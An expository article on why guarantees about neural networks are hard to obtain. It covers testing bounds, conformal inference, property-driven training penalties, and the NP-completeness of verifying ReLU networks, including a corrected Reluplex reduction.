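# Why it is hard to guarantee that a neural network satisfies a given property

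## Networks, properties and guarantees

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers so that the outputs match a collection of examples, such as photographs with labels or sensor readings with the correct steering command. People who use the trained network often also need a guarantee, for example that the output will never pass a certain limit, or that a flight controller will never issue a certain advisory in a certain situation. Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove or refute such statements. The field has held an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in their report on the latest round, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, that verification "remains an open problem".

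### The network

Most of this research concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers enter on one side, pass through a series of layers and leave on the other. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, layer i takes the list of numbers zᵢ₋₁ from the layer before it and computes

zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here Wᵢ is a matrix of weights, bᵢ is a list of constants called biases, and σ is an activation function, which usually acts on each entry separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z) for an input z. A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. The final layer usually has no ReLU.

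Without the activation function σ, the layers together would compute only a linear function plus a constant. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that a large enough network with σ can approximate any continuous function. This flexibility lets a network fit complicated data, but it also makes the network hard to reason about.

Training adjusts only the weights and biases. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, measures the error on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. After training, the weights are constant, so the network is a fixed function.

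A very small network is enough to illustrate most of the difficulties:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y anywhere between −1 and 1.

The network's first layer has weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), its output layer has weights (1, 1), and all biases are zero. At x = y = 0.5 the two ReLUs return 1 and 0, so the output is 1. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network, but with inputs between 0 and 1.

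### Properties and counterexamples

A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output lies in that set". One property for the small network is "the output never exceeds 2". Its input set is the square of all allowed pairs (x, y), and its output set is every number up to 2. Many authors call the condition on inputs the precondition and the condition on outputs the postcondition. A specification is a property written in a formal language that a program can check.

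A property fails exactly when it has a counterexample, which is an input in the allowed set whose output breaks the property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as a program looking for an input that meets the precondition but fails the postcondition, or concluding that none exists. The competition's specification files describe only the counterexample. For the small network, that would be an input with x and y between −1 and 1 and f(x, y) greater than 2. No input fits this description, so the property holds, but only just, since the output equals 2 along the whole edge x = 1. If the limit were 1.9 instead, the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample.

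Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but no single run can confirm that a property holds, because the property concerns every point in the set. The competition's organisers generally do not know the true answer to a problem beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool reporting it supplies a valid counterexample.

Properties from engineering have the same form. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the toy case of a network that controls a car driving behind another. Let v be the speed at which the gap closes and B a fixed rate of braking. The property is that whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B), the network outputs a braking rate of at least B. A separate proof about the motion of the two cars then shows that they never collide. The training data for such a network would be a finite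 list of gaps, speeds and braking commands, but the property covers every gap and speed in the range, including those missing from the list.

Verification can only check particular things that a network should or should not do. It cannot prove the network correct, because, as Albarghouthi notes, nobody can say mathematically what it is to recognise a cat.

### Two claims in one word

Neural networks often violate properties they were not trained to satisfy. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents a language for writing specifications, notes that networks "often struggle to learn" a required property from data alone. Even when a network does satisfy a property, people often cannot prove it. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that exact verifiers take exponential time and approximate ones lose precision.

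Neither claim implies the other. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives examples from networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For one property, the verifier found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace, so that network needed retraining. For another property, the verifier produced proofs for 41 of 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Those four may still satisfy the property, since a time-out is not evidence of a fault. A network can have a property that no one can prove in a practical amount of computing time.

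### Four kinds of assurance

Suppose someone intends to rely on the small network's output staying at or below 2. The weakest support is a test on 10,000 points in which no output exceeds 2. This establishes the property only at those points. Engineers tested an earlier collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judge even that insufficient to rule out faults in a network with continuous inputs.

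If the tester draws the 10,000 points independently at random from a known distribution and finds no violations, the test supports a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from that distribution violate the property. Komendantskaya mentions a newer generation of solvers that produce probabilistic guarantees. Such guarantees allow rare violations, and they no longer apply if the inputs come from a different distribution, for instance because an adversary picks them.

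A proof about a trained network covers every input in the set, but only for one setting of the weights, so it no longer applies if the network is retrained. The mathematical object in the proof can also differ from the running program. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that verifiers may use real-number arithmetic while the network computes with rounded numbers.

A guarantee by construction holds for every setting of the weights because of how the network is built. For example, if a network outputs min(2, f(x)) instead of f(x), its output cannot exceed 2. *HardNet* (2024) extends the idea to constraints that vary with the input.

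Some training procedures penalize the network each time it breaks the property on an example. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) point out in *HardNet++* that such penalties do not guarantee that the finished network respects the constraint. They make violations less likely, but someone still has to test or prove that the property holds. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) place these methods in the middle of a scale that runs from networks trained without any requirements to networks whose architecture contains the requirement. A guarantee ordinarily means that the property holds for every input, which requires either a proof or a network built to satisfy the property.

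### Verifiers, and the property they check most

A verifier is a program that takes a fixed, trained network and a specification of a property, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either "holds" or "violated". Liu and colleagues also require a complete verifier's "violated" to be correct.

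A program can easily be sound by answering "unknown" to everything, or always reach a definite verdict by answering "holds" to everything. A verifier that is sound and always reaches a definite verdict may still need more time than is available. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite considerable progress in complete verification, difficult properties often remain infeasible to decide with reasonable computing resources.

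The most studied property is local robustness. It applies to classifiers, networks that output one score per label and usually assign the label with the highest score. A classifier is locally robust at a chosen input x₀ if every input within a distance ε of x₀ gets the same label as x₀:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x₀)).

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single input variable. For a scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = 0.1, all 784 grey values may change at once, each independently by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. The property does not cover images further from x₀.

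Global robustness requires any two nearby inputs to receive the same label. No useful classifier can meet this requirement literally because, as Athavale and colleagues explain, wherever two classes border each other there are arbitrarily close inputs with different labels. Workable versions therefore exempt low-confidence cases. One version requires matching labels whenever the network classifies at least one of the two inputs with confidence above a threshold. Athavale and colleagues introduce a weaker version that requires matching labels only when the network's confidence is above the threshold for both inputs.

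When the output is a number instead of a label, Katz and colleagues require that small changes to the input never change the output by more than a set amount. The small network has this property everywhere in the square, because if x and y each change by at most δ, the output changes by at most 2δ.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes local from global robustness by the number of runs involved. Local robustness concerns the outputs of one run at a time, while global robustness relates two runs, so a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network together. This severely limits the size of the networks it can handle. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness could handle thousands of neurons when tools for global robustness could handle at most tens. Their own tool handles up to 500 ReLUs.

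### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting trouble runs as follows.

1. A guarantee covers infinitely many inputs. Rounding does not help much. With ordinary 32-bit numbers the square of allowed inputs to the small network still contains more than four billion billion pairs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need over 140 years.

2. Training and tests examine finitely many inputs. They leave the output at every other input open, unless something is known about how the function behaves between the tested points. For a linear function something is: its largest value on a square always occurs at a corner, so four runs settle the matter.

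3. A proof must follow the non-linear units, and this is hard in general. The one-variable network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns 0 at both ends of the range from −1 to 1 and returns 1 in the middle, so checking the ends is misleading. For networks with no non-linear units, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a whole range of verification questions reduce to linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLUs, Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every instance and that most computer scientists expect none.

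4. The cost grows with the input dimension, the number of input variables that are free to vary in the property. Cutting the range of each variable in half produces 4 pieces for the small network, 32 for a collision avoidance network with five inputs, and for the scanned digit a number of pieces with 237 digits.

5. Cheap approximations lose precision. A verifier can save work by computing a set that certainly contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If that set extends past the limit, the excess may be real or may be a product of the approximation, and the honest verdict is "unknown".

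Fitting the data does not establish that a neural network has a given property. For a large network, one also can't count on finding a computationally feasible proof after training, unless someone changes the network, the property or the meaning of "guarantee".

Premises 1 and 2 support the first half of that conclusion, and they would hold even if proofs were easy. The second half rests on premises 3 to 5 and is an expectation rather than a claim of impossibility. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, as the 41 proofs for collision avoidance show. Premise 4 is also weaker on its own than it looks. A purely linear function of 784 variables is easy to verify, so high dimension causes difficulty only in combination with non-linear units.

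The small network illustrates each way around the difficulty. Wrapping the output in min(2, ·) changes the network so that it can't exceed the limit of 2, and no proof about the weights is necessary. Restricting x to values between 0.6 and 1, and y to values between −0.5 and 0.5, changes the property. Both ReLUs are then active for every allowed input, so the function is 2x, which is at most 2 because x is at most 1. Accepting fewer than 3 violations in 10,000 random inputs changes the meaning of "guarantee", and an afternoon of testing can then provide one.

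## What training data and tests can establish

Training minimizes an average. Given N examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the usual procedure looks for weights that make

(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. Engineers then compute the same average on examples that they kept out of training. If those examples are numerous and future inputs come from the same distribution, the average loss in use will be close to the average in the test.

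A low average loss limits how often a network can violate a property. If the loss is at least 1 on every input where the network violates the property, an average loss of 0.001 means that this happens on at most one input in a thousand. But the network may still violate the property on every input in a rarely sampled set.

The small network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), whose output never exceeds 2 on the square from −1 to 1, shows how little of this the data may reveal. Three more ReLUs are enough to add a narrow spike:

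s(x) = (1/w) · [ReLU(x − 0.95 + w) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.95) + ReLU(x − 0.95 − w)]

Let w be one millionth. Then s is zero except in a strip two millionths wide around x = 0.95, where it rises to 1. On the line x = 0.95, the network with the spike returns at least 2.9, so it violates the limit of 2. If f was exactly right and inputs are uniform over the square, the spike adds only a third of a millionth to the average squared error. A test on 10,000 random points misses the strip 99 times in 100. If no training example lies in the strip, the training loss doesn't change.

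This spike needs weights of around a million, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. A known limit on how steep the function can be would rule out the spike, but the function's fit to the data doesn't establish such a limit.

Ordinary networks can also violate properties on much larger sets of inputs. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a small gliding drone that should follow a straight line downwards. The controller's typical error on test data was about 3% of its output range. One desired property was that the controller pitches the drone up whenever the drone is just above the line, moving fast and already pitching down quickly. The trained network violated this property on every random input they tried.

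### Counting clean tests

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and checks the property on each. Let p be the probability that a random input violates it. Then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which a clean run is not too surprising:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a network violated the property on more than 1% of inputs, at least one of 300 independent random tests would fail with a probability above 95%. So 300 tests without a failure put the violation rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and it takes 3 billion to put it below one in a billion.

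For the 1.5 million simulated encounters used to test an earlier collision avoidance system, the formula gives 2 in a million, assuming that the simulator drew the encounters independently and that the system passed every one. This is a strong result, but it covers only the kind of encounters the simulator generates. It also still allows 20 failures in 10 million such encounters, and it doesn't limit how severe each failure is.

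Katz and colleagues judged the 1.5 million encounters insufficient, and they raise the same doubt about a map of the advisories one network gives in head-on encounters. The map comes from a finite set of samples, so although it looks consistent, the network may give a wrong advisory at an input between them. Tests are still useful for finding faults. Simulations had already revealed one of the errors that their verifier found in the networks.

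### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests spend most of their effort on inputs where the output is nowhere near the limit. An adversarial search instead uses the network's own gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the input raises the output fastest. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the amount by which the output breaks the property, or comes close to breaking it.
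3. Take a small step in the direction that makes the violation worse.
4. If the step has left the allowed set, move to the nearest point inside it (this is the projection).
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then restart from another random point.

If the limit is lowered to 1.9, the small network without the spike violates it. At (0.3, 0.1) both ReLUs are active, so the output is 2x and the gradient points towards larger x. A search that starts there and takes steps of 0.1 finds a counterexample after seven steps, at x = 1, where the output is 2. At (−0.5, 0.2) both ReLUs are inactive, so the output and the gradient are zero and a search that starts there never moves. The same happens across a quarter of the square. Random restarts solve this problem, since the chance that ten random starts all land in that quarter is about one in a million.

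Restarting the search hardly helps against the spike. With the limit back at 2 and the spike added, the gradient outside the strip is exactly what it would be without the spike, so it doesn't guide the search towards the spike, and steps of 0.1 pass over it. The search ends at x = 1 with an output of 2, which is allowed, and reports no counterexample.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues deliberately produced this situation in trained networks (*SoundnessBench*, 2024). For each of 26 small classifiers with 10, 25 or 75 input variables, they picked ten inputs and one point near each. One part of the loss trained the network to misclassify these nearby points by a small margin, and another trained it to classify correctly any points PGD had found in the last 300 rounds of training. All 260 planted points became real counterexamples.

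They then attacked the networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a combination of several attack methods. In 206 of the 260 cases, the attacks found no misclassified input. The misclassified regions seem to be very thin. In one network, where the allowed perturbation was 0.5, the planted points lay on average 0.0003 from the nearest correctly classified input the researchers could find. In another, where the allowed perturbation was 0.2, the average distance was 0.0007.

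These networks are artificial, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training leaves such counterexamples. It shows that a search of five million gradient steps around one input can miss a counterexample, so the correct verdict after a failed search is "unknown".

### Putting the property into the loss

Another approach is to train the network to satisfy the property, which requires turning the property into a number that training can reduce. For "the output never exceeds 2", a natural penalty is max(0, f(x, y) − 2), which is zero when the property holds at (x, y) and otherwise equals the excess. Properties with several parts need a rule for combining penalties. "And" can become a sum, which is zero only if both parts are zero, and "or" can become a product, which is zero if either part is. For example, "clear of conflict must not have the highest score" means that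 at least one of the four other advisories scores higher, so its penalty is a product of four terms. Researchers call such translation schemes differentiable logics. Some use fuzzy logic instead, which gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

Flinkow and colleagues train on a weighted sum of two terms:

λ · (prediction loss) + (1 − λ) · (largest penalty over the allowed set)

Nobody can compute the largest penalty exactly without solving the verification problem, so they approximate it with a version of PGD.

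A network that minimizes such a sum may still violate the property, because the two terms can pull in different directions. Suppose that a faulty label asks for an output of 3 where the property allows at most 2. Write a for the network's output at that input and c for the weight on the penalty. The minimum of

(a − 3)² + c · max(0, a − 2)

lies at a = 3 − c/2 as long as c is below 2, so a weight of 1 leaves the output at 2.5. A weight of 2 or more brings it down to the limit. If one squares the penalty, which many people do to make it smooth, the minimum lies at a = 2 + 1/(1 + c), which is above 2 for every c.

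Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, study a cruder practice that is also common, which is to add the constrained quantity itself to the loss with a fixed weight. In their example, the task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level, say 0.5. The solution is x = π/6. But the minimum of cos x + c · sin x always lies at an end of the range, so no weight c yields π/6. For c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails. For c above 1, it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the constraint holds, but cos x is 1, its largest value.

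Penalizing only the excess over 0.5 would work in this example if the penalty weight were above √3, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. In practice the right penalty weight is unknown. They cite a network that had to have at least half its weights equal to zero, where the search for a suitable fixed penalty weight took seven training runs. They recommend methods that raise the penalty weight automatically while the constraint is violated and lower it again once there is slack. These methods deal with the conflict between the two terms, but Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data.

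Flinkow and colleagues measured how much a penalty achieves in practice. They trained a classifier for handwritten digits and several versions of the drone controller, with and without a penalty. They then checked each property on random inputs from the allowed set and on inputs chosen by an adversarial search. The figures below are for penalties from DL2, one of the differentiable logics. For the drone, the prediction error is a percentage of the controller's output range.

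| Property | Training | Prediction | Holds on random inputs | Holds on adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: outputs change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3 | data only | 99.3% correct | 85.6% | 0.5% |
| | with penalty | 97.0% correct | 98.1% | 92.4% |
| Drone: pitch down when far above the line | data only | 3.0% error | 96.9% | 34.4% |
| | with penalty | 5.5% error | 100% | 98.4% |
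| Drone: pitch up when just above the line, fast and pitching down | data only | 3.0% error | 0% | 0% |
| | with penalty | 10.2% error | 100% | 95.3% |
| Drone: output changes by at most 0.3 times the change in input | data only | 3.0% error | 57.8% | 0% |
| | with penalty | 15.4% error | 100% | 71.9% |

The improvement is large, especially on adversarial inputs, but the networks also become less accurate. The drone's prediction error roughly doubled for one property and rose fivefold for another, which suggests that the training data conflict with the properties in places. The loss of accuracy also depends on the choice of logic. A fuzzy-logic penalty made the digit classifier about as robust as DL2 did, but lowered its accuracy to 86.3%.

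None of these networks has a guarantee. In all three drone rows with a penalty, every random input passed, but the adversarial search found violations. There were probably few random tests, since all the drone percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests 64 test points. By the 3/n rule, 64 clean tests only put the violation rate below about 5%. The adversarial figures are also optimistic, since a stronger search might find more violations.

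Penalties can still help networks learn from less data, according to the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022). But *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes that the constraint is no longer available after training, so the network can't use it to check its predictions. For safety-critical uses, where the constraint must always hold, Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues build it into the output layer instead in *MultiplexNet* (2021).

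### Are statistical guarantees enough?

I think the best argument against insisting on a proof for every input is that people already accept brakes and engines once their failure rate is low enough. This argument also has a mathematical advantage.

The bound 3/n does not depend on the number of input variables or weights, so ten thousand tests without a failure give the same bound for a network with two inputs as for one with two million.

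Conformal inference extends this idea from pass-or-fail tests to bounds on the output. Suppose we run the network on 999 random inputs and sort the outputs from smallest to largest. If the next input comes from the same source, its output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so it lies at or below the 990th value with a probability of at least 99%. We can derive this bound without knowing anything about the network, as long as the old and new inputs are exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable.

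That 99% is an average over all the sets of 999 inputs the tester might have drawn. A tester with one particular set usually wants high confidence that the bound covers at least a share 1 − ε of future inputs. If the bound is the ℓ-th smallest of m values, the confidence is at least the probability that more than m − ℓ of m sampled values fall in the top ε of the distribution. When ℓ = m, this probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, the same calculation that gives 3/n.

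Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel of an image. They consider these networks too large for existing verifiers that give proofs. For one image, they run the network on 4,000 random perturbations, compress the outputs, and take the smallest convex set that contains them. They then run 8,000 further perturbations, measure how far the outputs fall outside the set, and enlarge it by a margin calculated using conformal inference. A pixel counts as robust if every output in the enlarged set gives it its original label.

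The result is 99.7% confidence that the set covers at least 99.9% of perturbations from the same distribution. A run took 18 minutes on average for a network with 12.5 million parameters and about two million input values. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image, and only slightly on how many pixels may change.

Verifiers can also use samples in their own calculations. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of each unit's values from sampled inputs, which gives narrower ranges than a calculation that must cover every input. These bounds hold for a chosen fraction of the allowed inputs, at a chosen level of confidence.

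For random sensor noise, guarantees like these may be enough. They are much weaker against an attacker, who needs to find only one of the perturbations that 99.9% coverage leaves out. The digit classifier trained on data alone satisfied its property on 85.6% of random inputs but only 0.5% of adversarial ones.

Coverage is also an average over inputs. *ConformalHDC* (2026), which applies conformal inference to decoding brain signals, describes coverage at the stated level for each input as the ideal, and average coverage as a more practical goal. If one street scene in a thousand contains a horse, a method with 99.9% coverage could fail on every scene with a horse. Testers can calibrate separately for each label, but this protects a rare label only if they have thought of it and have enough examples.

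Testing is harder when a network controls something, because its outputs influence its later inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that the network's input distribution is therefore not fixed, and that small errors can accumulate until the system reaches states it rarely encountered before. Even without this effect, the chance of an error grows with the number of decisions. If each decision independently has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, a run of a thousand decisions has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Testers can treat a whole run as a single sample, but the guarantee then applies only to that controller in that environment, and retraining the controller changes the distribution of runs.

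Statistical guarantees need relatively few simulations because they can ignore sets of small probability. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed when those sets can't be ignored. They consider a system that starts somewhere in a known set and moves for a fixed time, and they use random simulations to estimate the set of states where it can end up. An estimate can cover 99.9% of the probability and still miss a thin region far from the rest. They therefore require every reachable state to lie within a distance r of the estimate, and every point in the estimate to lie within r of a reachable state.

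Random samples can achieve this only under extra assumptions. The starting set must have no extremely thin parts, the sampling must not undersample any part of it, and there must be a known limit on how fast neighbouring states move apart. Even then, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose that r is a twentieth of the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and that the estimate should succeed with 95% probability. A lower bound proved by Liu and colleagues implies that the hardest systems then require more than a hundred samples with two variables, more than a million with six and more than ten billion with ten. The bound holds for every method based on independent random samples. In their experiments on a simulated robot arm, choosing the samples adversarially reduced the number needed, but it still grew with the number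 of variables in much the same way.

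## Why non-linear units turn a check into a search

A guarantee for every input has to come from the network's formula, and the difficulty of getting one depends mainly on the activation functions. Without activation functions, a standard calculation can quickly determine whether the network satisfies a given linear property, meaning one whose input and output sets are described by linear inequalities.

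### Networks without activation functions

Take two layers and leave out the ReLUs. The second layer receives W₁x + b₁ and computes

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The product W₂W₁ is another matrix, and W₂b₁ + b₂ is another list of constants, so a single layer could compute the same function as the two together. A hundred layers reduce to one in the same way. Without its ReLUs, the small network f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) becomes (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x.

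If every input variable has its own range, the largest output of a purely linear network is easy to find. Each variable takes the highest value in its range if its coefficient is positive and the lowest if its coefficient is negative. For a scanned digit with 784 grey values, that means 784 independent choices.

An input set can also link the variables, for example by requiring x + y ≤ 1. Finding a counterexample then means solving a linear program, that is, finding values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The list contains the conditions on the inputs, one equation for each unit of the network, and the condition a counterexample's output must meet. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) therefore states as a theorem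 that, without activation functions, one can decide in polynomial time whether a counterexample exists.

Solving a linear program also provides evidence when there is no counterexample. To break the limit of 2, an input to the linear network would need 2x > 2, but the input set requires x ≤ 1. Doubling the second inequality gives 2x ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. Farkas's lemma says that any unsolvable list of linear inequalities can be reduced to a contradiction like this by multiplying the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding the results. Those numbers give a short proof that no counterexample exists, which anyone can check.

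### Two states for every ReLU

A linear program can't express a ReLU. If two points satisfy a list of linear conditions, so does the point halfway between them. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both on the graph of ReLU, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) is not, because ReLU(0) = 0.

Once we know whether a ReLU is active or inactive, however, the problem disappears. An active ReLU returns its input z, so we can replace it with the equation "output = z" and the condition z ≥ 0. An inactive one becomes "output = 0" and z ≤ 0. The small network has two ReLUs, so there are four cases, each of which is a linear program:

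| ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x − y) | Part of the square | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ y and x ≥ −y | 2x | 2 |
| active | inactive | y ≥ x and y ≥ −x | x + y | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | y ≤ x and y ≤ −x | x − y | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ y and x ≤ −y | 0 | 0 |

Together, the four cases prove that the output never exceeds 2. Leaving one out would leave part of the square unchecked.

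Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2ⁿ linear programs. For the collision avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, this upper limit is a 91-digit number. Many of the cases may be impossible. For instance, no input to the one-variable network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) makes both ReLUs active. But finding out which cases are impossible also takes computation.

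Another way to write the problem keeps a single list of conditions and adds one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. Suppose we know that the ReLU's input z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. Then its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·a, y ≤ z − L·(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. All the difficulty now comes from requiring a to be a whole number. Allowing fractions would make the problem an ordinary linear program, but y could then take wrong values. For example, with L = −1, U = 1, z = 0 and a = ½, y could be anything up to ½ instead of 0.

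This form lets engineers use existing software for problems with whole-number variables, but it doesn't remove the 2ⁿ growth. Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers ran into this growth in practice with both forms. Before their work, tools designed for neural networks had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

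Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration altogether. They showed that a general method for finding counterexamples would also solve 3-SAT, one of the best-studied hard problems in computer science.

A 3-SAT problem is a formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Each clause contains three literals, which are true-or-false variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. 3-SAT is in NP, the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is the assignment. 3-SAT is also NP-hard, meaning that a program can translate any problem in NP into a 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, so a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems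 like 3-SAT that are both in NP and NP-hard are called NP-complete.

The proof builds a network from small parts, called gadgets, that imitate the formula. The network has one input per variable, set to 1 for true and 0 for false.

The gadget for "not" computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1.

The gadget for "or" takes the three literals of a clause and computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (sum of the three literals))

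For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", the sum is x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, so

y = 1 − max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, where the maximum is 1 and y is 0. For the other seven assignments, x₂ − x₁ − x₃ is zero or negative, so the maximum is 0 and y is 1. The ReLU is needed to keep y at 1 when two or three literals are true. With a plain sum, a clause with three true literals could make up for a clause with none.

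The network needs no ReLU for the "and" that joins the clauses. It adds up the outputs of the formula's m clauses. Each output is at most 1, so the sum equals m only if every clause is true.

If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, a counterexample to the property "the output is always below m" would be exactly an assignment that makes the whole formula true. The translation is also short, since each clause needs only one ReLU.

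Linear conditions that allow an input to be 0 or 1 also allow every value in between. If every input is ½, every literal is ½ too, whether negated or not. The literals in each clause then add up to 1.5, so every "or" gadget returns 1 and the network outputs m for any formula, even one that no assignment satisfies, such as the formula with all eight possible clauses on three variables.

The proof therefore needs another gadget to exclude such inputs. For a small number ε, Katz and colleagues added to each input x a part that computes

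max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that an x between 0 and 1 passes this check only if it is within ε of 0 or 1.

### The flaws in the proof and their repair

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) pointed out that this statement is wrong. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, both maxima are zero, so the gadget returns 0, which is in the allowed range. Every x between 0 and 1 passes. Setting every input to ½ also passes, so the network built in the original proof has a "counterexample" for every formula, satisfiable or not.

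Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and required it to equal exactly 0. The two maxima add up to the distance between x and ½, so the result is zero only if x is 0 or 1. With this change the translation works. Katz and colleagues published a different repair in a later version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the argument that the verification problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample as the certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and they gave no reason why one with polynomially many digits should always exist. If the shortest counterexample needed exponentially many digits, writing it down would take exponential time.

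Sälzer and Lange instead used the states of the ReLUs as the certificate. This takes one bit per ReLU, and once the states are given, solving a linear program shows in polynomial time whether a matching input exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) adds that a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length. So if there is any counterexample, there is a short one, and the original certificate was good enough.

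The theorem survived, and it turned out to hold for very simple networks too. Sälzer and Lange proved that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with k variables and m clauses, let every input range from 0 to 1 and let the network compute

Σ (distance of xᵢ from ½) − Σ max(0, 1 − (sum of the literals in clause j))

Computing the distance of xᵢ from ½ takes two ReLUs, as in the repaired gadget, so the network has 2k + m ReLUs, all in the same layer. The first sum is at most k/2, and it reaches k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output therefore reaches k/2 exactly at the assignments that make every clause true, so the property "the output stays below k/2" holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

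The problem also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, a single fixed negative number or a single fixed positive number. Sälzer and Lange conclude that a fast general method is unlikely to exist for any useful class of networks. In the one exception they found, the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, and the problem then takes only polynomial time however many linear units the network has.

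### Finding a counterexample and proving that none exists

NP-completeness strictly applies to the question "is there a counterexample?", where a "yes" answer has a short certificate. The opposite question, "does the property hold?", is coNP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* both state. The class coNP contains the problems where every "no" answer has a short certificate.

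If the limit for the small network is 1.9, the single point (1, 0) proves that the network violates it. The proof that the limit of 2 holds used four linear programs, and for n ReLUs the same kind of proof may need 2ⁿ contradictions, one for each combination of states. Much shorter proofs often exist, because one argument can rule out many combinations at once. But if every property that holds had a proof of polynomial length, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists believe that they differ. If they do differ, some networks have true properties with no short proof in any proof system that a verifier could use.

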